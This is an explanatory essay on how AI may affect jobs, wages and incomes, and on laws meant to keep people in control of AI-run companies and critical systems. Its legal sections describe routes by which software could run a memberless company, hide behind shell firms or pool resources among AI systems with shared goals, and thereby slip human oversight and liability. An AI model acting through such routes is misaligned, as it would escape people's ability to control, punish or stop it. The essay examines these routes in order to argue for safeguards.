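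The 19% is easy to misread as a rise in unemployment. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes an earlier figure from the same research as a 16% rise in unemployment, but a young person who doesn't get an exposed job may take another job or stay in education. A shift between occupations can create a gap even if no jobs are lost. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed occupations then employ 95 and the less exposed ones 105, a shortfall of nearly 10%, although all 200 people still have work.

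Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell. Anthropic's technical recruits also include far fewer juniors than before. Base pay has hardly differed between exposed and other jobs, perhaps because employers are slow to change salaries. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

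The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who compared occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but showed no similar fall where they mostly use Claude for help. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in the occupations where AI mainly helped. One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, and makes experience more useful.

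Education makes the result harder to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that to 9 points. The payroll data aren't enough to determine which figure better estimates AI's effect. The larger figure is better if AI replaces what colleges teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's real effect, while the smaller is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

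Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later decline could be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the most exposed jobs gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost 30, which leaves 17 points that the end of the boom can't explain. A more serious concern is that ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms, may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among the youngest workers was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in a national census survey, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the 19% without claiming that AI caused it.

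### Was it remote work?

Most occupations that AI can do can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians are near the bottom. If a study measures only exposure to AI, its estimates may therefore include effects of remote work.

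Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners because managers find it harder to supervise people they rarely meet, and beginners learn more slowly without experienced colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hires there have fallen by 14 to 29%, depending on the country.

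When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. They also found fewer junior hires at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, so their evidence doesn't depend only on estimates of which jobs people could do from home.

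The timing supports them too. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America. Some employees probably used AI without their firm reporting it, but that can't explain a decline that began before ChatGPT was available.

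The timing does less to explain why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, when remote work was several years old but AI was improving quickly. Remote work might still have a delayed effect, as firms gradually notice that their beginners aren't learning. Deming also thinks the two causes are connected, because remote work split junior jobs into routine, written tasks that AI could later take over.

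Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data. Unlike Lambert and Schindler, they found that AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires after accounting for remote work. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the data. Payrolls record people's ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and judged seniority from the job and the person's work history. Neither source records why a manager decided not to hire someone.

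Lambert and Schindler's findings don't rule out large effects of AI. They compared juniors with seniors, so if AI had reduced hiring of both by the same proportion, their method would have missed it. Their comparison also covers only the period up to 2025.

Unemployment among graduates under 29 has risen modestly, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, according to The Daily Upside, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise to remote work. That leaves about 0.2 percentage points for AI and everything else. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and cites this as evidence that AI is probably not responsible. This evidence is fairly weak, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap between AI-exposed and other jobs in occupations that employ few graduates.

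A Danish study linked surveys of who used AI at work to official earnings records and found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Surveying workers avoids guessing which jobs AI might affect. However, workplaces that adopted AI early may differ from others in ways that affect the comparison, and the data predate the AI agents of 2026.

Freelance markets react faster, since a client can stop ordering articles without dismissing anybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. AI is a much more plausible cause here, because the change was sudden and ChatGPT could do the tasks involved. But data from a freelance market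 is very weak evidence about salaried jobs.

The economist Jed Kolko calls this research "collectively inconclusive" in 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, which is a fair description of the evidence on causes. All of the research also concerns AI that still needs people for much of the work, so economists have to use models to study what would happen to wages if AI could do everything.

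### Which work does growth depend on?

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, built one of the clearest of these models. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the model, the cost of computing includes robots and their energy. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.

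He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is what the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Without more of it, either growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work is work that people value, but the economy can grow without more of it. An economy could become a thousand times larger with the same number of theatres, for example. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and live entertainment.

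Restrepo shows that machines would eventually do every type of bottleneck work. Suppose AI makes goods but only people deliver them, and the drivers can deliver at most 100 truckloads a day. Once the factories produce 1,000 truckloads a day, 900 stay in the warehouse. The owner would gain far more by using some computing power to drive trucks than by making more goods. People might still drive too, but growth would no longer depend on them.

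Wages then have a ceiling:

highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work

If an AI system needs 20 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit costs $2, nobody has a reason to pay the accountant more than $40 an hour. She can still earn something, because the computing she saves has other uses. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

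This has a drastic effect on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work and not to owners of capital. If computing power and human work are both measured in computations per second, the upper limit is:

labour share ≤ human work ÷ (human work + computing power)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ computations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. Together, 8 billion brains would perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷, so the limit today would be almost 100%. It would fall to 50% once computing power had grown between 80,000 and 8 million times, which would take 16 to 23 years from 2023 if computing power doubled every year. These dates are only an illustration, because a brain's computations may be a poor guide to the computing needed to copy a person's work. A pocket calculator, for example,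 does arithmetic with far less computing than a brain uses.

In this model, the labour share goes to zero in the long run, but wages don't have to fall for that to happen. If national income rose from 100 to 10,000 while total wages rose from 60 to 80, the labour share would drop from 60% to 0.8%, but workers would still earn a third more. Nearly all the new income would go to whoever owned the computers.

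Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider a wider range of outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines gradually learn to do harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may keep rising forever. If there is a hardest task and machines can eventually do it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation moves faster than investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where there aren't enough tools and buildings to keep them all productive.

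Restrepo rules out the first of these scenarios by assuming that AI can learn everything. Anyone who thinks people will keep inventing work that only people can do is disputing that assumption rather than his reasoning. Past automation gives their view some support, since new occupations appeared, but earlier machines couldn't learn those occupations as quickly as the people who moved into them.

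### A machine that makes ten meals an hour

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. For example, an AI-run robot might be able to make 10 meals or draft 100 contracts in an hour, while a person can make one meal or draft one contract. The robot gives up 10 contracts for each meal it makes, and the person gives up only one. The person should therefore cook, which leaves the robot more time for contracts.

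The principle shows that the person can do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Each meal the person makes saves a tenth of an hour of machine time. If the machine costs $50 an hour, its labour cost per meal is $5, so a restaurant would pay a person who makes one meal an hour at most $5 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to $1 an hour, the most the restaurant would pay falls to $0.10 an hour, even though the person cooks as well as before.

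Restrepo explains why people couldn't escape this ceiling by doing all the cooking to avoid competing with machines. In the textbook example of two countries that trade, a country that is large enough makes both goods, and its costs set the prices. Machines would be the large country here. People couldn't cook enough for a fast-growing economy by themselves, so machines would cook too, and human cooks would have to match their price.

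The person might not even get the $0.10. Employers also pay for kitchen space, insurance and spoiled food. If those cost $0.50 an hour more for a person than for the machine, a person who worked for nothing would still be too expensive. A minimum wage above the ceiling would also keep the person from being hired, unless the law restricted the machine too. And in a sector that has reached Cotra's stage of supremacy, where removing people raises output, a person working alongside the machine would reduce output.

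The most hopeful reply is that computing power could stay scarce, so that people would still be paid for work that saves machine time. The economist and blogger Noah Smith made this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), and Benzell and Fradkin discuss it in connection with Restrepo's model in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*. They mention the common comparison of people to ants, and say that a far more capable being might find ants useful if its own time were valuable enough. If customers would pay $1,000 for an hour of an AI system's time to design medicines, a cook who saves the system six minutes per hour of work is worth paying up to $100 an hour.

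However, that works only if the time saved in the kitchen can go to designing medicines, and a robot arm can't switch jobs the way a chip can. Suppose that computing accounts for $2 of the cooking machine's $50 hourly cost, and the robot's body and maintenance account for the rest. If computing became 20 times as expensive, the machine would cost $88 an hour, and the cook's wage ceiling would rise only from $5 to $8.80. People whose work takes a lot of computing to copy would gain much more. High prices also encourage companies to build more chips, so computing would stay scarce only while demand exceeded what factories could supply.

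### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Whether a person could live on $0.10 an hour depends on how many hours they would have to work for a meal, because the machines that pushed wages that low would also make things cheaper. In the table, "other costs" are ingredients, energy and space, and the person earns the highest wage that the machine's price allows.

| Machine cost per hour | Highest wage per hour | Other costs per meal | Price of a meal | Hours of work per meal |
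|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 | 1.4 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.14 | 1.4 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $2.00 | $2.10 | 21 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $4.00 | $4.10 | 41 |

If all costs fall together, the person is no worse off. If only the machine gets cheaper, a day's three meals take 63 hours of work. If the machines' owners also bid up the price of land and energy, the person is even worse off. So the danger is cheap labour combined with expensive resources.

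Restrepo argues that workers as a group couldn't end up poorer than before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they did before, and earn the same wages. In a competitive economy nobody would gain from moving workers into such a zone, so they must already earn at least as much outside it. The argument is about total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal as long as others gain more.

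It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI needs farmland, water and electricity, and AI companies might outbid it for all three. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land. But not everyone owns land. Landlords would gain from higher rents, while a tenant with no savings would face both lower wages and more expensive housing.

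Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the pessimistic case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He accepts that comparative advantage would leave people with work they could sell, but points out that the theory doesn't rule out wages too low to live on. If companies can copy AI workers much faster than they can add factories and land, each additional worker has less of both to work with and produces less. People would then compete for wages with AI workers that need no food or housing. Better technology might raise everyone's productivity enough to offset this, but it might also introduce production methods in which human labour is of little use.

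Horses are the usual example. They could still pull a plough after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and the land that grew it. The comparison is imperfect because horses couldn't own anything, vote, or buy from one another. Barnett himself notes that people could live well on other income even if their wages collapsed.

The optimists share some of Barnett's concern about resources. Smith worried that AI might compete with people for energy, and Restrepo names limited resources as the weak point of his own proof. They differ from Barnett on whether machines could increase the supply of land, energy and materials as fast as they increased the supply of labour. AI could plausibly make solar power much cheaper. It would have more trouble adding land in cities where people want to live, though people without jobs would have less reason to live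 there.

The outcome also depends on who would be bidding against people for those resources. Irwin and colleagues describe two stages proposed by Korinek and Lee Lockwood. In the first, labour's share of income falls, but people are still the main consumers, so machines produce mostly for them. In the second, AI systems also consume resources for themselves. Starvation wages seem much more likely in the second stage, which resembles Scott Alexander's economy without human customers.

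A milder outcome has a precedent in Britain's first industrial revolution. Irwin and colleagues note that real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker grew quickly. Wages eventually rose as workers found new jobs in the factories. Full automation would leave no such jobs, so that recovery is a poor guide to what would follow.

### Why an electrician's pay might rise first

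Machines can already do much more office work than physical work, so some physical workers could earn more until machines can do their jobs too. Suppose a customer will pay $200 for a job that takes an hour of design and an hour of wiring, with $120 going to the designer and $80 to the electrician. Then AI cuts the cost of the design to $1. Far more customers can afford the job, but there are no more electricians than before, so customers bid the price of an hour's wiring up towards $199. Once a robot can do the wiring for $30 an hour, the electrician's pay drops to $30 or less.

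Restrepo's model produces the same pattern when software limits automation. Workers who do the last bottleneck tasks earn a large premium, because the economy needs more of that work and machines can't do it. Once AI can do the last task their skills are good for, the premium disappears and their pay drops suddenly. If computing power is the limit instead, the machines exist but there are too few to replace everyone at once, so wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout.

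The amount of work robots could do would depend on how many had been built, as well as on computing power. Estimates of how fast factories could build humanoids suggest that robot electricians would remain rare for several years after the first one worked. Human electricians would therefore probably have some warning, and their pay might decline gradually over years.

Two things could shorten the period of high wages for electricians. Office workers who lost their jobs could retrain, and a few hundred thousand new electricians would bring down the price of wiring even without robots. But retraining takes years, and a 50-year-old accountant may not want to work on ladders. AI could also direct untrained people through earpieces, and trained electricians would then have to compete with them for work.

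The Los Angeles Times links new American factory and construction jobs to AI investment, which fits the beginning of this story. But more jobs don't necessarily mean higher pay, and 21,000 jobs is a small change in a country with well over 100 million workers. A long rise in the pay of electricians and mechanics relative to office staff would be better evidence.

### Work that people want from people

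Restrepo mostly rejects the objection that customers may care whether a human does the work in some services. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist were as good as the best in the world, knew them perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his model, a machine with enough computing power can make up for any such shortcoming, which limits even a therapist's wage.

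That is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so where customers are paying partly for the person. Chess programs have been far stronger than people for decades, but spectators still prefer to watch people play, and more computing can't provide a game between two people. If such a service has no machine substitute at any price, Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply to it, and its price can rise as customers get richer.

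Even a modest preference for services provided by humans would keep the labour share above zero. If people spent 20% of national income on such services, and half of that went to the workers, the labour share would stay at 10% however much the economy grew. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, 10% would be more than all of today's wages. Workers would be comfortable if that money were spread widely.

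A preference for human workers might not be enough to sustain jobs and wages. A million spectators can watch the same two chess players, so even a strong preference for human champions could support only a few hundred careers. Childcare, waiting tables and nursing would spread the income among many more people because each worker can serve only a few customers at a time. But many people who had lost other jobs would compete for these, which would hold wages down. Customers would also need some way to know that a bowl was made by hand or that a voice on the telephone was human. Otherwise, human workers would have to compete with the price of a cheap machine imitation.

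Two people without capital can both benefit from trading haircuts and music lessons, but this doesn't provide them with food. To buy food from an automated farm, they need to sell something to its owners. The number of such jobs would therefore depend heavily on how much the owners wanted from human workers and how many owners there were.

The law can create a similar exception by requiring a person. Nuclear power stations must have a minimum crew, and in most countries only a human judge can sentence someone to prison. Machines cannot legally replace these workers, so the cost of computing does not cap their pay, which would depend instead on how many other people could apply for the same jobs. A profession that limits its numbers through licences can keep its pay high, but a job open to anyone would attract many people with few alternatives, which would push pay down.

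A legal requirement may also protect very few jobs. If the law requires only that a qualified person sign each building plan, one engineer could sign hundreds of AI-drawn plans a day, leaving other engineers with nothing to sign. Limiting each engineer to five plans a day would protect more jobs but make buildings more expensive. Companies in competitive industries might also move work to countries without such rules, which is easier for accountancy than for teaching or hospital care.

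### Living on something other than wages

If wages collapse, a person's standard of living will depend on what she owns and what others give her. Suppose she works 2,000 hours a year and needs $30,000 to live on. At $5 an hour she earns $10,000, and at $0.10 she earns $200. If her savings return 5% a year, she needs about $400,000 saved to make up the difference at the higher wage and nearly $600,000 at the lower one.

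Someone with savings on that scale might do very well, because she would own a small part of the machines that had replaced her. Profits would probably be high in a fast-growing automated economy, at least for the companies that succeeded. But most people have far less, and those just starting work have almost nothing. Young adults have traditionally built up capital by saving from their wages, which they couldn't do once wages had fallen to pennies. Anyone who wanted to live on capital would have to acquire it while work still paid, or inherit it.

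The other source is transfers. Restrepo mentions a universal income, and treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Whether an economy could afford this depends mostly on how much it had grown. Paying everyone $30,000 a year takes a third of national income if output is $90,000 a person, but only about 3% if output is $900,000. A rich automated economy could therefore keep everyone well above subsistence even if human work was worth almost nothing, provided whoever controlled the income agreed to share it.

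The hardest period might come before that. Suppose AI takes over half of all office jobs while output per person has grown by only a tenth. Electricians might be having the best years of their careers, but governments would be collecting less, because much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. Far more people would need help, and the wealth expected to pay for it wouldn't exist yet.

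## Which laws keep people in charge, and what else could?

Companies would probably hold most of the wealth in an automated economy, since the law lets a company own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Every company today has people who own or run it. If the law allowed a company to exist without them, an AI system could control wealth that no person had any claim to.

### A company with no members

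Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could do business on its own account, and that American law already offered a suitable kind of company. He meant the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners are called members. His method has four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
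2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any machines and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves.

The company then has no members and the software makes its decisions. The software could be as simple as a program that resells cloud computing. The company would need a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could arrange for one in advance. The company would still have to obey the law, and a state could ask a court to dissolve it.

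Matt Scherer, who writes about AI and law, objects to the last step, arguing that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left. He points out that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute, and that the same New York law describes cases in which an LLC survives for a time with no members. A model law that several states have adopted gives a memberless company 90 days before it must dissolve, but lets the operating agreement change that period. Virginia sets no default limit.

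Legislators allowed LLCs without members for modest purposes, such as so that a lawyer could set up a company and hold it until a client wanted one. Bayern therefore has good evidence that an LLC can lack members for a while, but weaker evidence that a court would tolerate this for decades. His fallback is for the founder to create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then have a member if a judge required one, although no person would be a member of either. A dishonest founder could also invent a member's name.

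### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to act faster than ordinary ones, keep knowledge that ordinary ones lose when staff leave, and be impossible to punish meaningfully. Immunity from punishment is most useful to criminals, so he thinks such companies would do best in crime. One could match hired killers with customers, for example, and pass its fees through layers of other companies.

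He also shows how easily a company can hide who controls it. Researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. This is strong evidence that software could conceal itself behind a company, but not that it could run one well. LoPucki reported in 2018 that most commentators thought algorithms could already run profitable businesses. That view looks premature given the San Francisco case involving toilet seat covers.

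LoPucki lists four changes that would prevent or control such companies. Governments would have to regulate how developers program advanced AI, forbid algorithms to control companies, make every company name its real owners, and trace international payments as they happen. He doubts any of this will come in time, because governments compete for the fees that companies pay to register. A company can register in one place and operate in another, and courts generally apply the law of the place of registration to questions about who runs it. Gervais and Nay (2023) point out in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* that a single permissive American state would be enough for AI-run companies to operate nationwide.

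Later events mostly support LoPucki's pessimism. He cited an estimate that an early bill requiring companies to name their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a later version in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies the law had covered.

### Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, attracted worldwide attention in June 2026 with a plan for "non-human corporations". His government had sent the bill to the Senate in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each "automated company" would still need a human administrator to oversee it, and that administrators who let AI make decisions would have to supervise the results. The bill also requires a human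 promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

Milei argues that legal status would let the state tax, inspect, punish and close businesses that AI will run anyway. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that prison can't frighten an AI system, as tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* reports. Harari's objection is weaker while the bill requires a human promoter who could lose everything, but it would be much stronger if a later government dropped that requirement to attract investors.

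Delaware's draft law goes further by allowing an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with no directors, managers or employees, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The company would have one member, either a person or another company, who must give it enough capital. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the member wouldn't be liable for the company's debts unless it left the company short of capital or used it to break the law or commit fraud. The AI agent would have to keep a log. The company couldn't do banking and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Delaware would run the scheme as a trial, with most tests limited to 24 months. Legislators are expected to consider it in January 2027.

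Delaware is a small state, but its experiment matters because 68% of the Fortune 500 were registered there in 2022. John Nay, who warned in 2023 about the effect of one permissive state, helped announce the draft. His company, Norm AI, encodes laws into AI systems, so it could profit from a law that required this.

The main dispute is about who would pay for damage. Suppose an AI company with $1 million in capital causes $50 million of harm. Its victims would receive at most $1 million unless a court found that capital inadequate. Ordinary companies limit their owners' losses in the same way, but people run them, and those people can be sued or imprisoned for what they do. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the state's plan could protect powerful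 AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. Delaware's secretary of state says the aim is to define who is liable.

The draft also doesn't guarantee that a person ultimately owns the company, because the single member can itself be a company. An AI company's owner could be an LLC of the kind Bayern described, unless the final text or the officials who admit applicants prevent it.

Arbel (2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. Victims could pursue the owner. The company would also own the computing power its AI systems need, so those systems would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. Over time, each company should come to behave like a single agent that responds sensibly to fines, which would help courts decide whom to punish. But if the shared goals were bad, the same process would bring misaligned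 systems together and give them access to money.

### Laws against AI personhood

Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood (*The Rights Monster*). In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard introduced a similar bill because he thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Public Radio Tulsa, 2026, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). A Kentucky legislator wants a law in 2027 to stop criminals from blaming AI for what they used it to do (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

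These laws make it harder for people to shift blame to their software, but most would hardly affect Bayern's company, because the LLC, not the software, is the legal person. The software only determines what the LLC does.

A Missouri bill comes closer to addressing the problem because it would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce thinks the bill's definitions are unclear and would invite lawsuits. Even if the bill passed, an AI-run company formed in Delaware might still do business in Missouri, since Delaware law would decide who could manage it.

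Hoel and Aguirre recommend requiring a natural person to control every AI system. They also recommend registering the systems and requiring decisions that a court can read. The control requirement would deal with Bayern's two companies that own each other, because an inspector would follow the chain until it reached a person. It would not reveal whether that person made any decisions.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

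Some laws require people to be present at a particular machine. The strictest American example is the nuclear control room. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift, all federally licensed. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls. Only licensed people may operate the controls. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve breaking the plant's licence conditions to protect the public. Operators must also pass a practical test every year, so the rules help preserve their skills as well as their jobs.

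Filling four posts around the clock takes about 17 people (4 × 4.2), before holidays and sickness. But regulators can lower the requirement without repealing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one room. That takes about 13 people, or roughly one per reactor. In 2024 the commission also proposed rules for advanced reactors that would let companies justify their own staffing plans, with simpler licences for people at reactors that stay safe without human action. Some developers of very small reactors hope to run them from a distant control centre or make them fully automatic. If a reactor can't melt down, a full crew would add little safety, but removing it would also remove the people who could refuse to supply power to a data centre.

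The North American Electric Reliability Corporation requires the people who control the high-voltage electricity network in real time to be certified. These operators can order power stations to change their output, and can cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Control centres must also have a backup they can switch to within two hours. The certification standard doesn't set a minimum number of operators or limit how many decisions software can make. It also doesn't cover the local crews who would have to drive to substations, as crews in Ukraine did in 2015.

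Article 14 of the EU AI Act is Europe's main rule on human oversight. It applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and firing or to keep critical infrastructure safe. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Under a separate article, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

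Article 14 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it doesn't require anybody to be able to do the work without AI. It also doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

California is the first place in this group to protect workers directly from an AI manager. In September 2026 it banned dismissal decisions made by AI alone, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. The ban would probably have allowed Luna's dismissal of the shop worker who was late, because people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's advice before acting on it. It also doesn't require employers to keep anyone in work, so the people running a company can still decide to close a whole department because AI can do its job.

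### The person who takes the blame

All these rules can fail by turning a person into a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for someone who gets the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company that built it.

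A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on a safety driver to watch the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, because she had been streaming a television show, but her job was to stare at a road for hours while almost nothing happened. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 that people do this kind of monitoring badly.

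A reviewer under California's law could end up in the same position. If a company gives her 240 recommended dismissals in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. She might approve them all because she can't find a reason to refuse, and the company could then tell a dismissed worker who sued that a human had made the decision.

Regulators could require a minimum time per case and forbid employers to punish reviewers for disagreeing. They could also insert plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer rejects. If she approves 19 out of 20, she is signing off on decisions without supervising them. The test would be cheap, and it would be fairer to the reviewer than waiting for a disaster.

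### Keeping skill without keeping people at the controls

Requiring people to run everything by hand would preserve their skill, but it could also lead to more deaths wherever machines are safer. Drills are a compromise. Suppose a plant's automation causes $10 million of accident damage in an average year, while people at the controls would cause $30 million. The automation also has a 1% chance each year of failing completely, which would cost $2 billion without a trained crew and $500 million with one. Keeping a trained crew costs $3 million a year.

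| Who runs the plant | Ordinary accidents | Expected cost of a total failure | Crew | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | $10 million | $20 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Machines, with people in control 5% of the time | $11 million | $5 million | $3 million | $19 million |
| People only | $30 million | $0 | $3 million | $33 million |

With these invented figures, the drills are clearly worth their cost. But if the chance of total failure were 0.1% instead of 1%, machines alone would cost $12 million and the plant with drills $14.5 million. A government that still wanted the drills would have to defend them on other grounds, such as keeping a crew who could refuse an order. Nobody can precisely measure a one-in-a-thousand risk for a new kind of system, so an owner who doesn't want to pay for a crew will always be able to argue that the risk is too low to justify one.

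### Keeping the power to stop

A stop switch is more useful if someone other than the AI company controls it. Today a data centre's electricity often comes from a separate utility, and its chips may belong to a cloud provider. A company that buys its own power station and builds its own data centres no longer depends on either. Regulators could require separate ownership, or require that the utility and the cloud provider can each cut off service without using software that the AI system runs.

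A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a federal department that could order dangerous AI systems off the internet or make them inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill has been in committee since September. The department could abuse this power, for example by disconnecting a rival party's systems before an election, so it would need a court or a second agency to approve its orders.

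A legal power to stop a system is of little use if hospitals and payments can't run without it. A government could limit how much of an essential service depends on any one system. If no system were allowed to handle more than a fifth of a country's payments, officials could switch one off and keep about four-fifths running. The systems would have to run on different models, or the same fault might appear in all of them. Customers would also pay something to keep at least five systems running when one would be enough.

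### Keeping an income

Governments can't simply tax wages to support people whose wages have disappeared. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work could raise, as a share of national income:

maximum revenue = *L* ÷ (1 + *εL*)

Here *L* is the labour share, and *ε* describes how strongly taxable wages respond to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the government can raise at most about 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, and just under 5% when the labour share is 5%.

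They suggest instead taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies already bill for. A 10% tax would raise $0.10 on every $1 of tokens a customer buys. Cloud providers would check the AI company's token counts, since the company could under-report them. If outside checks failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and then inspect the system from inside. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would also receive some revenue.

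The proposal has a large gap if the goal is to replace taxes on wages. It covers only final customers and exempts AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay nothing. Even without the exemption, a low rate would raise little. Suppose the government collects $15,000 a year in taxes on an accountant's salary, and AI can do the same work with $2,000 of tokens. A 10% tax would raise $200, and making up the loss would require a rate of 750%. Companies that run AI models on their own computers would also be hard to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A broad tax on consumption or profits might raise more, although multinational companies are good at moving profits to low-tax countries.

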